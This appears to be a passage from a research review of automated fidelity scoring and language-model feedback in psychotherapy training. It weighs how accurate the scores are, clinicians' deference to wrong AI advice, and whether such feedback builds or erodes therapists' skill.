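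The experts were not asked in either exercise whether the advice was correct. They judged actionability by whether the feedback gave concrete suggestions, clarity by whether it was easy to read, and usefulness by whether they would feel comfortable giving it to someone they supervised. "Ask the client what might get in the way of the homework" could earn full marks on all three, even if the therapist had already asked. The experts could not listen to the sessions, because the team had kept no recordings, and the paper does not describe them checking the advice against transcripts. In the paired comparison, both versions of the feedback started from the same scores, so a wrong score would have affected both.

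A fairly simple experiment could show how much these ratings depend on the scores. Researchers could give the program some deliberately wrong scores, mix the resulting feedback with the rest, and see whether experts rated it lower. If they did not, the 4.62 would mainly measure how well language models write.

### What the software does not know

Good therapists change their plans for reasons a transcript may not show. *"It's hard to argue with a computer"* (Hirsch et al., 2018), a study of therapists' attitudes to CORE-MI, gives the example of a therapist adapting to a client who seems drunk. Such a therapist might drop the agenda, ask short closed questions and work out how the client will get home. A fidelity scale could mark the session down for an abandoned agenda, few open questions and no homework, and the therapist would be advised to correct all three.

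A language model could take into account whether the client had been drinking if the therapist asked about it aloud, but not if the therapist noticed slurred speech or a smell of alcohol and said nothing.

Other relevant information lies outside the session. One CTS-Psy item asks whether the therapist's strategies followed from the formulation, which is the therapist's working explanation of what causes the client's problems and keeps them going. The therapist may have written the formulation in the notes or discussed it in supervision without repeating it to the client that day. A program that has only the transcript then has to infer the formulation, whereas a supervisor can ask the therapist about it.

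Some trainees have described receiving feedback that lacked context. *AI-Augmented Psychotherapy Education*, by Louie, Converse and colleagues, describes the introduction of a training platform called CARE into two courses for 29 doctoral students of clinical psychology. CARE assesses each of a student's replies for skills such as empathy and questioning, and suggests better wording. In the first course, nine students used it on recorded role plays with classmates. One reported that it sometimes mixed up the therapist and the client, which made the feedback inaccurate. Another said that it mostly advised empathising and validating, although there were many other techniques to use. A third felt that it judged each reply separately from the rest of the conversation.

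In the second course, where students practised with simulated patients, 16 of 25 wished the feedback covered the whole session. The teaching staff began adding their own written feedback. Students valued the suggested wordings, and one expected to use some of the phrases in future sessions. The tool is meant to give students wording they can reuse, but a poor suggestion could reach a client in the same way.

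CARE's feedback came from Llama 2, an old model by 2026 standards, so newer systems may be less repetitive. Louie and colleagues relied on students' reports and did not measure their skills. Their study shows that transcript errors and missing context lead to advice that trainees consider wrong or irrelevant, but it does not show that anyone's therapy got worse.

### Working for the score

Feedback can also change what therapists aim for. One student in the same study worried about having "learned how to orient towards receiving positive feedback from CARE" rather than towards supporting a person. This is a single remark, but it comes from someone who had used the system for weeks.

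Motivational interviewing is especially prone to this problem because its reports rely on counts. A therapist can raise the ratio of reflections to questions without listening any better, by rephrasing "Do you want to stop?" as "You want to stop."

Motivational interviewing is supposed to work by getting clients to voice their own reasons for change (change talk). Arguments against change are called sustain talk. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. Reflections about taking medication tended to draw out change talk, and reflections about not taking it drew out sustain talk. After questions about not taking it, patients replied with sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. A simple count of reflections or questions doesn't distinguish those about taking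 medication from those about not taking it.

Affirming patients and stressing their control are good practice in MI, but the patient's next statement after such remarks was neutral nine times out of ten. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, a study of clients with substance use problems, had a similar result. Clients produced change talk after "MI-consistent" remarks 44 times, when chance predicted 43. Questions and reflections aimed at change did elicit change talk.

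*Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises a meta-analysis in which therapists who used more of the approved methods heard more change talk, but also more sustain talk. The amount of change talk did not predict whether clients changed their behaviour, but change talk as a share of the two kinds combined did. A therapist who adds reflections of every kind may therefore get more of both and leave the balance unchanged. Pellemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which counsellors at the Dutch suicide prevention helpline used MI techniques consistently but drew out too little change talk.

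These studies show that good counts do not always accompany good results. They do not show that automated feedback has caused therapists to pursue good counts for their own sake, and the evidence for that is still mostly anecdotal.

*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes training software in which a simulated patient opens up as the trainee's scores accumulate. After each turn, a language model gives the trainee four ratings from 0 to 2, three for aspects of empathy and one for exploration, meaning questions that invite the patient to say more. The program adds up the ratings, counting exploration three times, multiplies the sum by 0.2, and adds the result to a running total. The patient starts to share personal details when the total reaches 4.5 and the most sensitive ones when it reaches 10.

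By this formula, a trainee who got full marks for exploration and none for empathy would gain about 1.23 points a turn, including a small constant. The patient would begin to open up on the fourth turn and be fully open by the ninth. The lowest rating is 0 and the total does not decay, so a hurtful remark never lowers it. In a test with 20 clinicians and trainees, exploration accounted for almost all of the change in the patient's openness. The simulation teaches trainees to ask and follow up, which is worth learning, but it could also teach them that persistent questions are enough.

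### What even a correct score can advise

If the score is right and the therapist did leave something out, the benefit to the client of correcting it depends on how closely fidelity is related to outcomes, and on average the relationship is weak. In *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, Power, Noble and colleagues (2022) combined 62 studies in which trained raters had scored sessions. They distinguished adherence (whether the therapist used the prescribed methods) from competence (how skilfully the therapist used them). They defined integrity as adherence and competence together, plus whether the therapy was distinct from other treatments.

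| What raters scored | Correlation with outcome, ordinary analyses | Correlation with outcome, analyses that allow for differences between therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Competence | 0.17 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Integrity | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The last column matters because some therapists get better results for other reasons, such as warmth, and may also score higher on competence. If two clients were picked at random, the one whose therapist scored higher would have the better outcome about 55 times in 100 with a correlation of 0.17, and about 51 times with a correlation of 0.03. The 0.03 estimate comes from only 517 patients, and its margin of error runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so the true correlation could still be 0.17. The results for integrity are more encouraging, but they rest on only seven samples, and the studies defined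 integrity in different ways.

Software errors would usually weaken the link between scores and outcomes further. If a program's scores correlate at 0.75 with human scores, and its errors are unrelated to outcomes, a correlation of 0.17 between human scores and outcomes falls to about 0.13 for the program's scores.

The averages hide large differences between treatments. Power and colleagues found the strongest links between competence and outcome in cognitive therapy and in the treatment of anxiety. In treatments for addiction, where MI is common, higher competence was associated with worse outcomes. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012) reported that competence strongly predicted improvement, even after accounting for patients who shared a therapist. The raters used a scale written for that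 therapy, which suggests that advice based on a specialised scale may deserve more weight than advice based on a general one.

The true link between skill and outcome may also be stronger than the averages suggest, because clinical trials select and monitor their therapists, which leaves little variation in skill to study. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, studied 85 patients in ordinary practice in Stockholm. The patients improved considerably, but neither the therapists' adherence nor their competence predicted how much. Variation was limited here too, because there were only 23 therapists and about three quarters of those tested passed the competence threshold. Bergvall and colleagues argue that patients may benefit when therapists apply a treatment's principles flexibly. A report that lists omissions can discourage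 this.

Scores may be most informative at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* summarises a study by Branson and colleagues in which competence had no linear effect on outcomes, but the most competent tenth of therapists had better results and the least competent tenth had the worst. Flags are also more often right for therapists who miss many items. A program that identified the few therapists in serious difficulty could therefore do more good than one that gave everyone three suggestions.

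Nearly all of this research concerns overall scores, so it cannot show that correcting one particular item, such as asking about obstacles to homework, will help a client. Chen and colleagues examined individual remarks and found that an increase of one standard deviation in a therapist's empathy was associated with less than a tenth of a standard deviation more disclosure in the client's reply. They did not measure whether clients' symptoms improved.

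Another approach is to base feedback on what predicts recovery instead of on a fidelity scale. In *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, Malins, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) tested a ten-week programme for therapists that uses automated "prognostic" feedback on session content. This early study mainly examined whether the programme was practical and acceptable to therapists.

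## Whether clinicians defer to a wrong assessment

A wrong assessment does harm only if someone acts on it. If software wrongly reports that a session contained too little guided discovery, the therapist may change how they work, ignore the report, or check the transcript and find the mistake.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence, or to overlook what the machine did not flag. A therapist who believes a false flag may stop doing something that was working. A supervisor who trusts a report that flags no problems may never look for one the software missed. Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct criticism. Those who distrust every score avoid acting on false flags, but they also learn nothing from the correct ones.

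None of the studies discussed here gave a therapist or supervisor a deliberately wrong skill score. Some recorded how counsellors and students reacted to real automated feedback, but did not establish whether the feedback was right. The others compared clinicians' responses to right and wrong output, but about diagnosis or treatment, not therapists' skills.

### Counsellors and students with real feedback

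Hirsch, Soma, Merced and colleagues (2018), in *It's hard to argue with a computer*, asked 21 counsellors to conduct a mock motivational interviewing session, scored it with CORE-MI, and interviewed them about the report. The title quotes one of the counsellors. The ten novices seemed willing to accept the scores because they saw a computer as objective. The 11 experienced counsellors were more likely to question a score that did not match their own view of the session. Some counsellors also struggled to understand what the measures meant, which would make the scores harder to dispute.

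These interviews suggest who is likely to defer, but not whether the clinician or the software is right. A novice who accepts a low mark for empathy may deserve it. An experienced counsellor who rejects the same mark may know something the software doesn't take into account, or may dislike the criticism. All 21 interviewees thought the tool could be used for feedback and supervision, though four worried that workplaces would misuse it.

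A classroom trial came closer to observing behaviour. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran during the second of the two courses that used CARE, the training platform that suggests better wordings. Over five weeks, 25 doctoral students completed 171 practice conversations with simulated patients. After each conversation, the platform randomly picked one of four review exercises. The exercises differed in whether students got automated feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular replies.

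In the exercise on particular replies, students who received feedback saw their own words beside the software's alternative. They described the differences, considered how the patient might have responded to the alternative, and wrote what they would say now. They revised 15 of 17 replies, blending their own wording with the software's in ten and copying the software's version outright in five. Students without feedback revised five of ten replies.

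Nobody judged whether the original replies were better than the suggested ones, so the 15 revisions can't be counted as 15 cases of deference. If a suggestion was an improvement, a student who copied it learned something that a student who kept the original missed. Blending the two replies doesn't prove critical thought either, since a student can make a good reply worse by mixing in a poor suggestion.

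The wording of the exercise also differed between the two groups. Students who got no feedback were asked whether they would keep or modify their reply, while those who got feedback were told to write how they would respond now, with no mention of keeping the original. This difference may explain some of the gap between 15 of 17 and five of ten. With so few replies, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 15 even if feedback made no difference and the replies were independent. Students completed the exercise after only 16 of the 88 sessions that offered it, so the replies probably come from the keener students.

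Students in the trial rated feedback combined with reflection on particular replies as the most useful exercise, at 5.90 out of 7, against 4.61 for reflecting on the whole session without feedback. Yet in the next practice session after the combined exercise, their use of strong questions fell by 0.129 relative to the whole-session exercise, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.25.

Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been "fighting back" against the feedback and trying approaches that the measure did not capture. The fall could equally have happened because students followed the feedback. CARE's feedback covered empathy, validation and reflections as well as questions, and a student who takes advice to reflect or validate more may well ask fewer questions.

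The result may also be due to chance, because the team compared three exercises on four skills and one significant difference could easily arise among that many comparisons. A software fault also disrupted 48% of the sessions assigned to whole-session reflection. The counts came from a classifier that matched expert labels for strong questions 78% of the time.

Students varied in how much they trusted the AI feedback. In an end-of-course survey, 17 of the 25 listed unhelpful AI feedback as a concern. Of the ten who remembered the exercise that combined feedback with reflection on particular replies, six liked being able to engage critically with the feedback instead of treating it as the gold standard. In the pilot, however, some students at first saw the feedback as authoritative.

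### When the researchers know the advice is wrong

To measure deference, researchers need to know which advice is wrong. In 2023, a Canadian team showed 83 psychiatrists, most of them still in training, clinical notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression. Each note came with a short summary and a treatment recommendation. Two of the four summaries left out important material, and two of the recommendations contradicted clinical guidelines.

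The psychiatrists could tell good recommendations from bad ones, rating correct ones an average of 3.37 on a five-point scale and incorrect ones 1.80. They were less alert to faulty summaries, which scored 2.95 against 3.60 for good ones, even though they could check them against the full note. One faulty summary omitted the patient's side effects and the serious stress in her life. Omissions from a summary seem harder to notice than a plainly wrong recommendation.

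But this experiment measured only opinions of the advice, and a low opinion may do little to stop clinicians from being misled. In an earlier experiment, psychiatrists chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients after seeing software recommendations that were sometimes wrong. They rated the wrong recommendations as less useful but still made less accurate choices after seeing them. Psychiatrists who knew less about AI were more likely to follow the software.

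Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians and trainees four real case records each and asked whether they would refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four records, a program underlined sentences that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion. Participants decided correctly 62.5% of the time when the suggestion was right, 40.0% when it was wrong, and 66.7% when there was no suggestion.

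The difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians is more striking. When the program's suggestion was wrong, trainees got all four of their decisions wrong, while trained clinicians got four of six right. When the suggestion was right, trainees got 11 of 16 right and trained clinicians got nine of 16. The trainees apparently followed the program more often, which helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

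These percentages rest on only ten decisions with wrong advice. The overall difference between right and wrong advice was not statistically significant, but the difference in pattern between trainees and trained clinicians was. The wrong suggestions concerned only two children, whose cases may simply have been harder. For one of these children, three of the six people who decided without the program were right, compared with two of the six who saw its wrong suggestion.

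A much larger Swedish experiment deals with this problem by testing people on the same images with and without advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students, who classified each as a normal eardrum, an acute infection or fluid behind the eardrum. The participants then saw the same images in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three.

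The advice raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%, but on the three images where the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%.

| First answer | Software's suggestion | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

When participants were right at first and the software gave a different answer, they gave up their own in 174 of 322 cases (54%). When they were wrong at first and the software was right, they ended up with the right answer in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). They were therefore about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. The advice raised accuracy because most of it was correct, and there is little sign that participants could tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

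In 284 cases, participants dropped a right answer that the software had just confirmed, so some people would have changed their answers regardless of the software's advice. The counts for correct advice need some caution because they imply a final accuracy of 78% on those images, while the paper reports 83% elsewhere. The counts for wrong advice match the rest of the paper.

The most striking figures come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories that determine follow-up, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

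| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, which is the closest equivalent here to a false flag. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, points out that the researchers did not test anyone without the suggestions. The gap of 37 to 60 points between the columns therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of correct ones.

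The same qualification applies to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. Each physician worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

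Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14 points across all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

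In the trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from deferring to wrong recommendations. As Sánchez (2026) notes in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the trial can't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken it. Deference can be reduced. In a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about how far to trust each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

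### Overlooking what the software did not flag

In all of these experiments, the software showed clinicians something wrong. If it misses a problem instead, they have nothing to disagree with.

The best evidence on missed problems again comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes a study in which ten National Health Service readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that the readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time with the AI. In many cases they seem hardly to have looked at the lesion, rather than weighing it up and wrongly deciding to trust the AI. The study was small, and the researchers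 had deliberately included many AI errors.

A therapist's feedback report can lead to the same mistake. Pillai and colleagues' program comments on only three categories, so a reader can easily assume the homework was fine because the report doesn't mention it. Supervisors may also use scores to decide which sessions to open. They would then miss any problem that the scoring missed in a session with good scores, because nobody would play the recording.

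In breast screening, a trained reader looks at every mammogram, so relying on software can make an existing human check less careful. Supervisors in the children's services described earlier, however, reviewed actual practice in only 5% of their meetings. Where nobody was reviewing sessions, software that catches half of the problems is still an improvement. Clinics that already review sessions carefully would be worse off if they cut back because the scores look good. No study discussed here measured whether this happens.

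### Distrust, and good advice thrown away

Therapists often say that they distrust AI. In *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed 18 practising psychotherapists in the United States in early 2025 about generative AI in general, not about skill scores. Most were comfortable using it for drafting and brainstorming if they wrote the prompts, checked the output and could delete it. They became wary when its use came close to clinical judgement. One used ChatGPT for other tasks but would not ask it to work out what was going wrong with a client, and said, "I rely on people for that."

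Automated scoring does not meet most of these therapists' conditions for trust. Judging whether an intervention suited a client is close to the core of their expertise, and when an employer runs the software, the therapist controls neither the prompt nor what happens to the result. Several of their other worries, such as commercial incentives and pressure from insurers, would also apply to scoring. Still, one therapist had considered asking an AI for a second opinion on a case, as a kind of "AI supervisor".

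They also worried that clients and junior colleagues would rely too heavily on AI, but felt that their own training and caution protected them. The mammography results give some reason to doubt that. Even radiologists in the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

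Distrust of AI can lead clinicians to mark down good advice without making them much more wary of bad advice. The Canadian researchers gave psychiatrists identical summaries and recommendations, telling some that AI had produced them and others that the patient's own psychiatrist had written them. Correct recommendations scored 3.13 with the AI label and 3.61 with the human one. Incorrect recommendations scored 1.75 and 1.86, too close to tell apart. The difference between these two gaps fell just short of statistical significance.

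Sánchez describes another trial in which physicians may have failed to use good advice. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the wrong questions, but the trial did not measure which. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may be more persuasive as well as more accurate.

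The same drawback appeared on a small scale among the trained clinicians in the autism study. They resisted most of the wrong suggestions, but they also decided wrongly in seven of the 16 cases where the program was right, an accuracy of 56% compared with 68% when they had no advice.

The evidence that clinicians distrust automated assessments doesn't rule out deference, because the same person can do both. The Swedish doctors gave up 174 right answers and kept hundreds of wrong ones. A survey in which therapists say they are sceptical of automated scores would not show that they catch the errors.

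### How much experience helps

Less experienced people usually defer more. This was true of the radiologists and in the autism study, and Hirsch and colleagues' counsellors described the same tendency. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, those at a higher level of training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias, although the researchers warn that the sample was small.

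The Swedish results are less clear-cut. These are the figures for the three images with wrong advice.

| Group | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 points |
| Doctors, up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Doctors, 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 points |
| Doctors, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 points |

The most experienced doctors ended up with the highest accuracy, but their accuracy fell by as many points as anyone else's. They lost about 36% of their right answers, the same share as doctors with six to ten years of experience, while students lost 51%. Much of the most experienced doctors' advantage came from knowing the answer in the first place. Experience seems to reduce deference mainly by giving people an answer of their own, but it does not reliably make them stick to it.

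This matters for choosing who should check a therapist's scores, because an experienced therapist may have little practice in rating sessions. A clinician who has treated people for 20 years but has never used the CTS-Psy may have no firm view on whether a session met a particular item, and in that respect is more like the medical students than the senior doctors. Trainees are in the weakest position, and much of this software is intended for them.

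A clinic cannot find the errors by asking therapists how sure they feel, because wrong advice can mislead people without making them less confident. Hedman and colleagues found that, on images with wrong advice, accuracy fell by 16 points after the advice appeared, but average confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6. In the autism study, participants were about as confident when the program had misled them as when it had helped.

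### What carries over to a score for skill

Therapists have a personal stake in a score of their own skills, unlike radiologists reading a mammogram. This could make them more or less likely to defer to a wrong score. Most people would rather believe a flattering score than a harsh one, so therapists may contest mistaken criticism but accept scores that miss real problems. An anxious trainee might instead accept every criticism. Therapists also know what they were trying to do at each moment, which gives them grounds to disagree that radiologists don't have. Supervisors have less of a stake in the score, but they also know less about the session unless they listen to the recording.

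The second difference is that a skill score can't be quickly checked against fact. A panel of specialists could establish the right answers for the eardrum images by combining the photographs with a middle-ear pressure test and the child's clinical history. The only standard for a therapy session is another expert's opinion, and experts sometimes disagree. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

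Scores for some skills are much easier to check than others. A therapist can search the transcript for a minute to see whether they discussed homework, but to check a low score for collaboration, they would have to go through the session and judge it as a whole. Pillai and colleagues' software was fairly accurate on homework but close to guessing on collaboration. If deference grows with the difficulty of checking, therapists will defer most on the skills that the software scores least accurately. This is a prediction, but the two findings behind it are each reasonably well supported.

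Giving quotations and reasons with an assessment may help less than designers hope. In the autism study, the program underlined the sentences behind its conclusion, but the trainees still followed it when it was wrong. According to the same review, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong output more. When a therapist is flagged for failing to do something, there is also no passage to quote.

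The common objection that planted-error experiments include too many errors is weaker for skill scores, where such error rates are not extreme. Sánchez points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a mammography system in clinical use would produce. But under the earlier assumptions, Pillai and colleagues' program mislabels about 18% of all items, and nearly half of its flags are false. The experiments are still artificial in other ways. No patient's care depended on the answers, and the Swedish doctors had 30 seconds for each image, whereas a therapist can take a report home.

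Whether deference does harm on balance depends on who is usually right when the person and the software disagree. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the software is right. Let a be the share of those in which the person changes to the right answer, and b the share of the remaining disagreements in which the person gives up a right answer. The average change in right answers per disagreement is then:

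qa − (1 − q)b

In the Swedish experiment, a was 0.51, b was 0.54 and q was 0.83, which gives a gain of about 0.33. People could not tell good advice from bad, but they still gained because the software was usually the one that was right.

A competent supervisor, by contrast, would make the assessment worse by deferring as readily as the Swedish doctors did. Suppose a supervisor listens to a session and scores all 60 items of the CTS-Psy before seeing the output of Pillai and colleagues' program. The assumptions are again that 20% of items are unmet and that neither the supervisor nor the program has an overall bias. A second supervisor's ratings are treated as the truth, the two supervisors agree as well as the pair in Pillai and colleagues' study did, and the first supervisor and the program make their errors independently. The supervisor and the program would then disagree on about 13 items,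 and the program would be right about four of them, so q is about 0.3. If the supervisor gave way on half of the disagreements, the number of wrong items would rise from about 5.6 to about 8.2.

Deferring to the software can make more sense for someone with less expertise or less knowledge of the session. A first-year trainee may be wrong in most disagreements with the software, and could gain from deferring even without being able to tell which criticisms are sound. A supervisor who has not heard the session has not formed a judgement of it, and a moderately accurate score may be a better guide than the therapist's own account. The people most inclined to defer are therefore sometimes those who gain most from it, at least in the short run. Whether they go on to develop their own judgement is a separate question.

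Clinicians also defer to wrong advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. Trainees presumably defer to mistaken supervisors too. But a trainee can ask a supervisor to explain a criticism, whereas a therapist who gets a written report usually has nobody to ask. The supervisor may also withdraw the criticism after hearing what the client was like that day.

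An experiment on skill scores could settle much of this. Therapists and supervisors would rate recorded sessions that a panel of experts had already scored, read reports containing known false flags, known omissions and correct criticisms, and then rate the sessions again. A control group would rate the sessions twice without a report, to show how often people change their ratings unprompted. Half of the therapists could rate their own sessions and half a stranger's, to test whether it matters whose work the software is scoring.

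## Whether automated feedback builds or erodes therapists' skill

A trainee who follows mostly sound advice from software will probably do better in the next session. It is less clear whether that trainee will be a better therapist two years later, or could manage without the software.

Automated feedback might build therapists' skill because people improve by practising and finding out soon afterwards how they did. Creed and colleagues cite research in which feedback on recorded sessions improved therapists' skills, and software could provide such feedback after every session.

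Automated feedback could erode therapists' skill at judging their own sessions, which includes noticing that an explanation didn't work or that the client agreed too quickly. Therapists who receive an automated assessment every week have less reason to make their own. This would be deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it.

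Both arguments could be right, because they are mostly about different skills. Therapists who use scoring software still ask the questions and offer the reflections unaided, and get as much practice at this as before. But the software takes over the assessment, so they could get better at motivational interviewing and worse at telling a good session from a poor one.

### Who could lose what

An experienced therapist who reviews sessions on the way home may stop once an automated report does it for them. They would be losing a skill they already had, so repeated tests of that skill should show a decline.

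A trainee who has had scores since the first week may never form the habit. Nothing declines in this case, so a study that compares people before and after they get the software would miss it. Researchers would have to compare these trainees with others who learned without scores.

A supervisor who reads scores instead of listening to recordings loses practice at rating. Supervisors who open only the low-scoring sessions may also lose their sense of what an ordinary session sounds like. These losses may be small in routine services, where supervisors seldom review sessions anyway. They would be greater in training clinics, where supervisors do listen to recordings.

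### Trials of practice with feedback

*Development and Evaluation of ClientBot* (Tanana, Soma and colleagues, 2019) reports an early randomised trial with 151 non-therapists recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read a short introduction to open questions and reflections, then chatted by text with a simulated client for about 20 minutes. Half got immediate feedback on how they used each skill. The feedback stopped for the last five minutes, when the program prompted everyone to show their best listening skills.

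| Share of replies | Feedback group, start | Feedback group, end | Control group, start | Control group, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections | 8.6% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| Open questions | 23.8% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Either | 32.4% | 32.5% | 34.1% | 24.7% |

The feedback group clearly learned to use more reflections, but these replaced some open questions, so the group's combined use of the two skills was no higher at the end than at the start. Tanana and colleagues report that the feedback group used 31% more listening skills than the control group, but this gap opened because the control group's use of them declined. The simulated client also moved from small talk to longer statements about problems during the chat, so the start and end are not strictly comparable.

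The program that gave the feedback also counted the reflections in the final test. Its agreement with human coders ranged from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.79, depending on the type of remark. Some of the improvement may therefore come from participants learning what the program counts as a reflection. The simulated client might also have responded to reflections in a way that invited more of them, so the researchers asked everyone to answer the same five client statements. Reflections made up 34.6% of the feedback group's answers and 18.2% of the control group's. But the same program counted these reflections too, and the test came only minutes after the training.

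A more recent trial used a language model to write the feedback. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested CARE, the training platform described earlier, on 94 novices with less than a year of counselling experience. Each novice chatted with a simulated patient for ten minutes, practised with a second for 20, and finished with a third for ten. Half could read CARE's feedback on their replies during the practice, and nobody had feedback in the last conversation.

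The table gives the change from the first conversation to the last, in percentage points. A dagger marks the results that were statistically significant.

| Share of replies | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6† | +5.4 | 15.0† |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7† | 2.3 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6† | 4.1 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9† | −5.5 | 0.4 |

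The feedback group improved on reflections and questions, but not by significantly more than the group that only practised. The study therefore doesn't show that feedback caused those gains. Louie and colleagues note that the gains, at 0.32 and 0.36 standard deviations, are similar to the 0.29 to 0.49 in a study of human supervision during role plays. That comparison uses the feedback group's change over time, whereas the difference between the two groups was only about 0.2 standard deviations on each skill.

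The effect on empathy was large, at 0.72 standard deviations, and feedback probably caused it because participants were randomly assigned to the groups. Nearly two thirds of the difference came from the practice-only group getting worse. The last patient was less open about feelings, and Louie and colleagues think this led novices to collect facts. Feedback seems to have prevented a decline in empathy more than it taught new skills.

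The classifiers that counted these skills were trained on the same expert-annotated conversations as the model that wrote the feedback. This evaluation is less circular than the one in the ClientBot trial, because the programs were separate and three experts labelled about a tenth of the participants' transcripts to help tune and check the classifiers. But if the original annotators valued emotional reflection too highly, both programs would have the same bias. Several participants complained that the feedback kept recommending empathy and validation.

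Louie and colleagues also measured how well people judged their own performance, by comparing each person's rank on confidence with their rank on skill. Feedback did not significantly change the gap between the two ranks. People who only practised went from underrating their listening skills by an average of 11.6 percentile points to overrating them by 5.7, even though their empathy had fallen. The difference between the groups was not significant.

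The weakest performers overrated themselves the most. Part of this pattern would appear even if everyone judged themselves equally well, because a noisy test puts some people in the bottom group through bad luck. Still, the results suggest that many novices have little self-assessment skill to lose, and they provide no evidence that feedback teaches it, at least in a 75-minute session.

Participants' comments also hinted at dependence. Some felt less secure in the last conversation, when they could no longer check the feedback, and one worried about becoming a "generic text counselor" by adopting the software's wording. These comments do not measure skill, and the novices took their final test minutes after practising, so it could not show whether their skills lasted. In the classroom trial of the same platform, students used fewer strong questions after one of the feedback exercises, so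 the laboratory results may not carry over to a course.

Malins and colleagues studied only nine working therapists and had no control group. The therapists spent 32 hours over ten weeks on training and deliberate practice, which means repeatedly practising the skills a person is weak at. Their skill scores rose by 2.57 standard deviations, a very large change. The share of clients whose depression reliably improved rose from 58% in the ten weeks before the programme to 61% during it, and the share whose anxiety reliably improved rose from 65% to 75%, but neither rise was statistically significant.

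The therapists' thirty-two hours of coaching and practice could have produced the gain in skill without any software. Few clients agreed to automated assessment, so the therapists got less of it than the researchers had intended. The software also predicted client outcomes rather than scoring the therapists' technique. The results are encouraging for deliberate practice but provide little evidence about the effect of fidelity scores.

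### Project AFFECT and its circular outcome

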